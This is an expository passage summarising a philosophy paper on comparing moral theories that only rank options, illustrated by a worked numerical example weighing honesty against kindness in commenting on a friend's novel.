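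*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* discusses theories that rank options without specifying how far apart they are. It expresses doubt that a plausible moral theory could leave this out entirely. A reasonable theory should at least imply that giving $4,999 to charity is slightly worse than giving $5,000, and that bombing a school is much worse than either. The paper therefore represents such theories by a set of value functions instead of one, just as Chile's latitude is a range and not a single number.

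For the novel, suppose the blunt truth (A) scores 6 for honesty and praise (C) scores 0, and a point of kindness is worth 2 points of honesty. A and C then both have a sum of 6. If the honesty principle implies only that the tactful truth (B) is nearer to A than to C, B's honesty lies between 3 and 6 and its sum between 4.4 and 7.4, which leaves the choice open. If the principle implies that B is at least four fifths of the way from C to A, its sum is at least 6.2 and it wins on every function in the set. If each principle gives only an order, the set is so large that it excludes an option only when another is at least as good on both principles and better on at least one. That rules out making no comment to the friend, but leaves the blunt truth, the tactful truth and praise.
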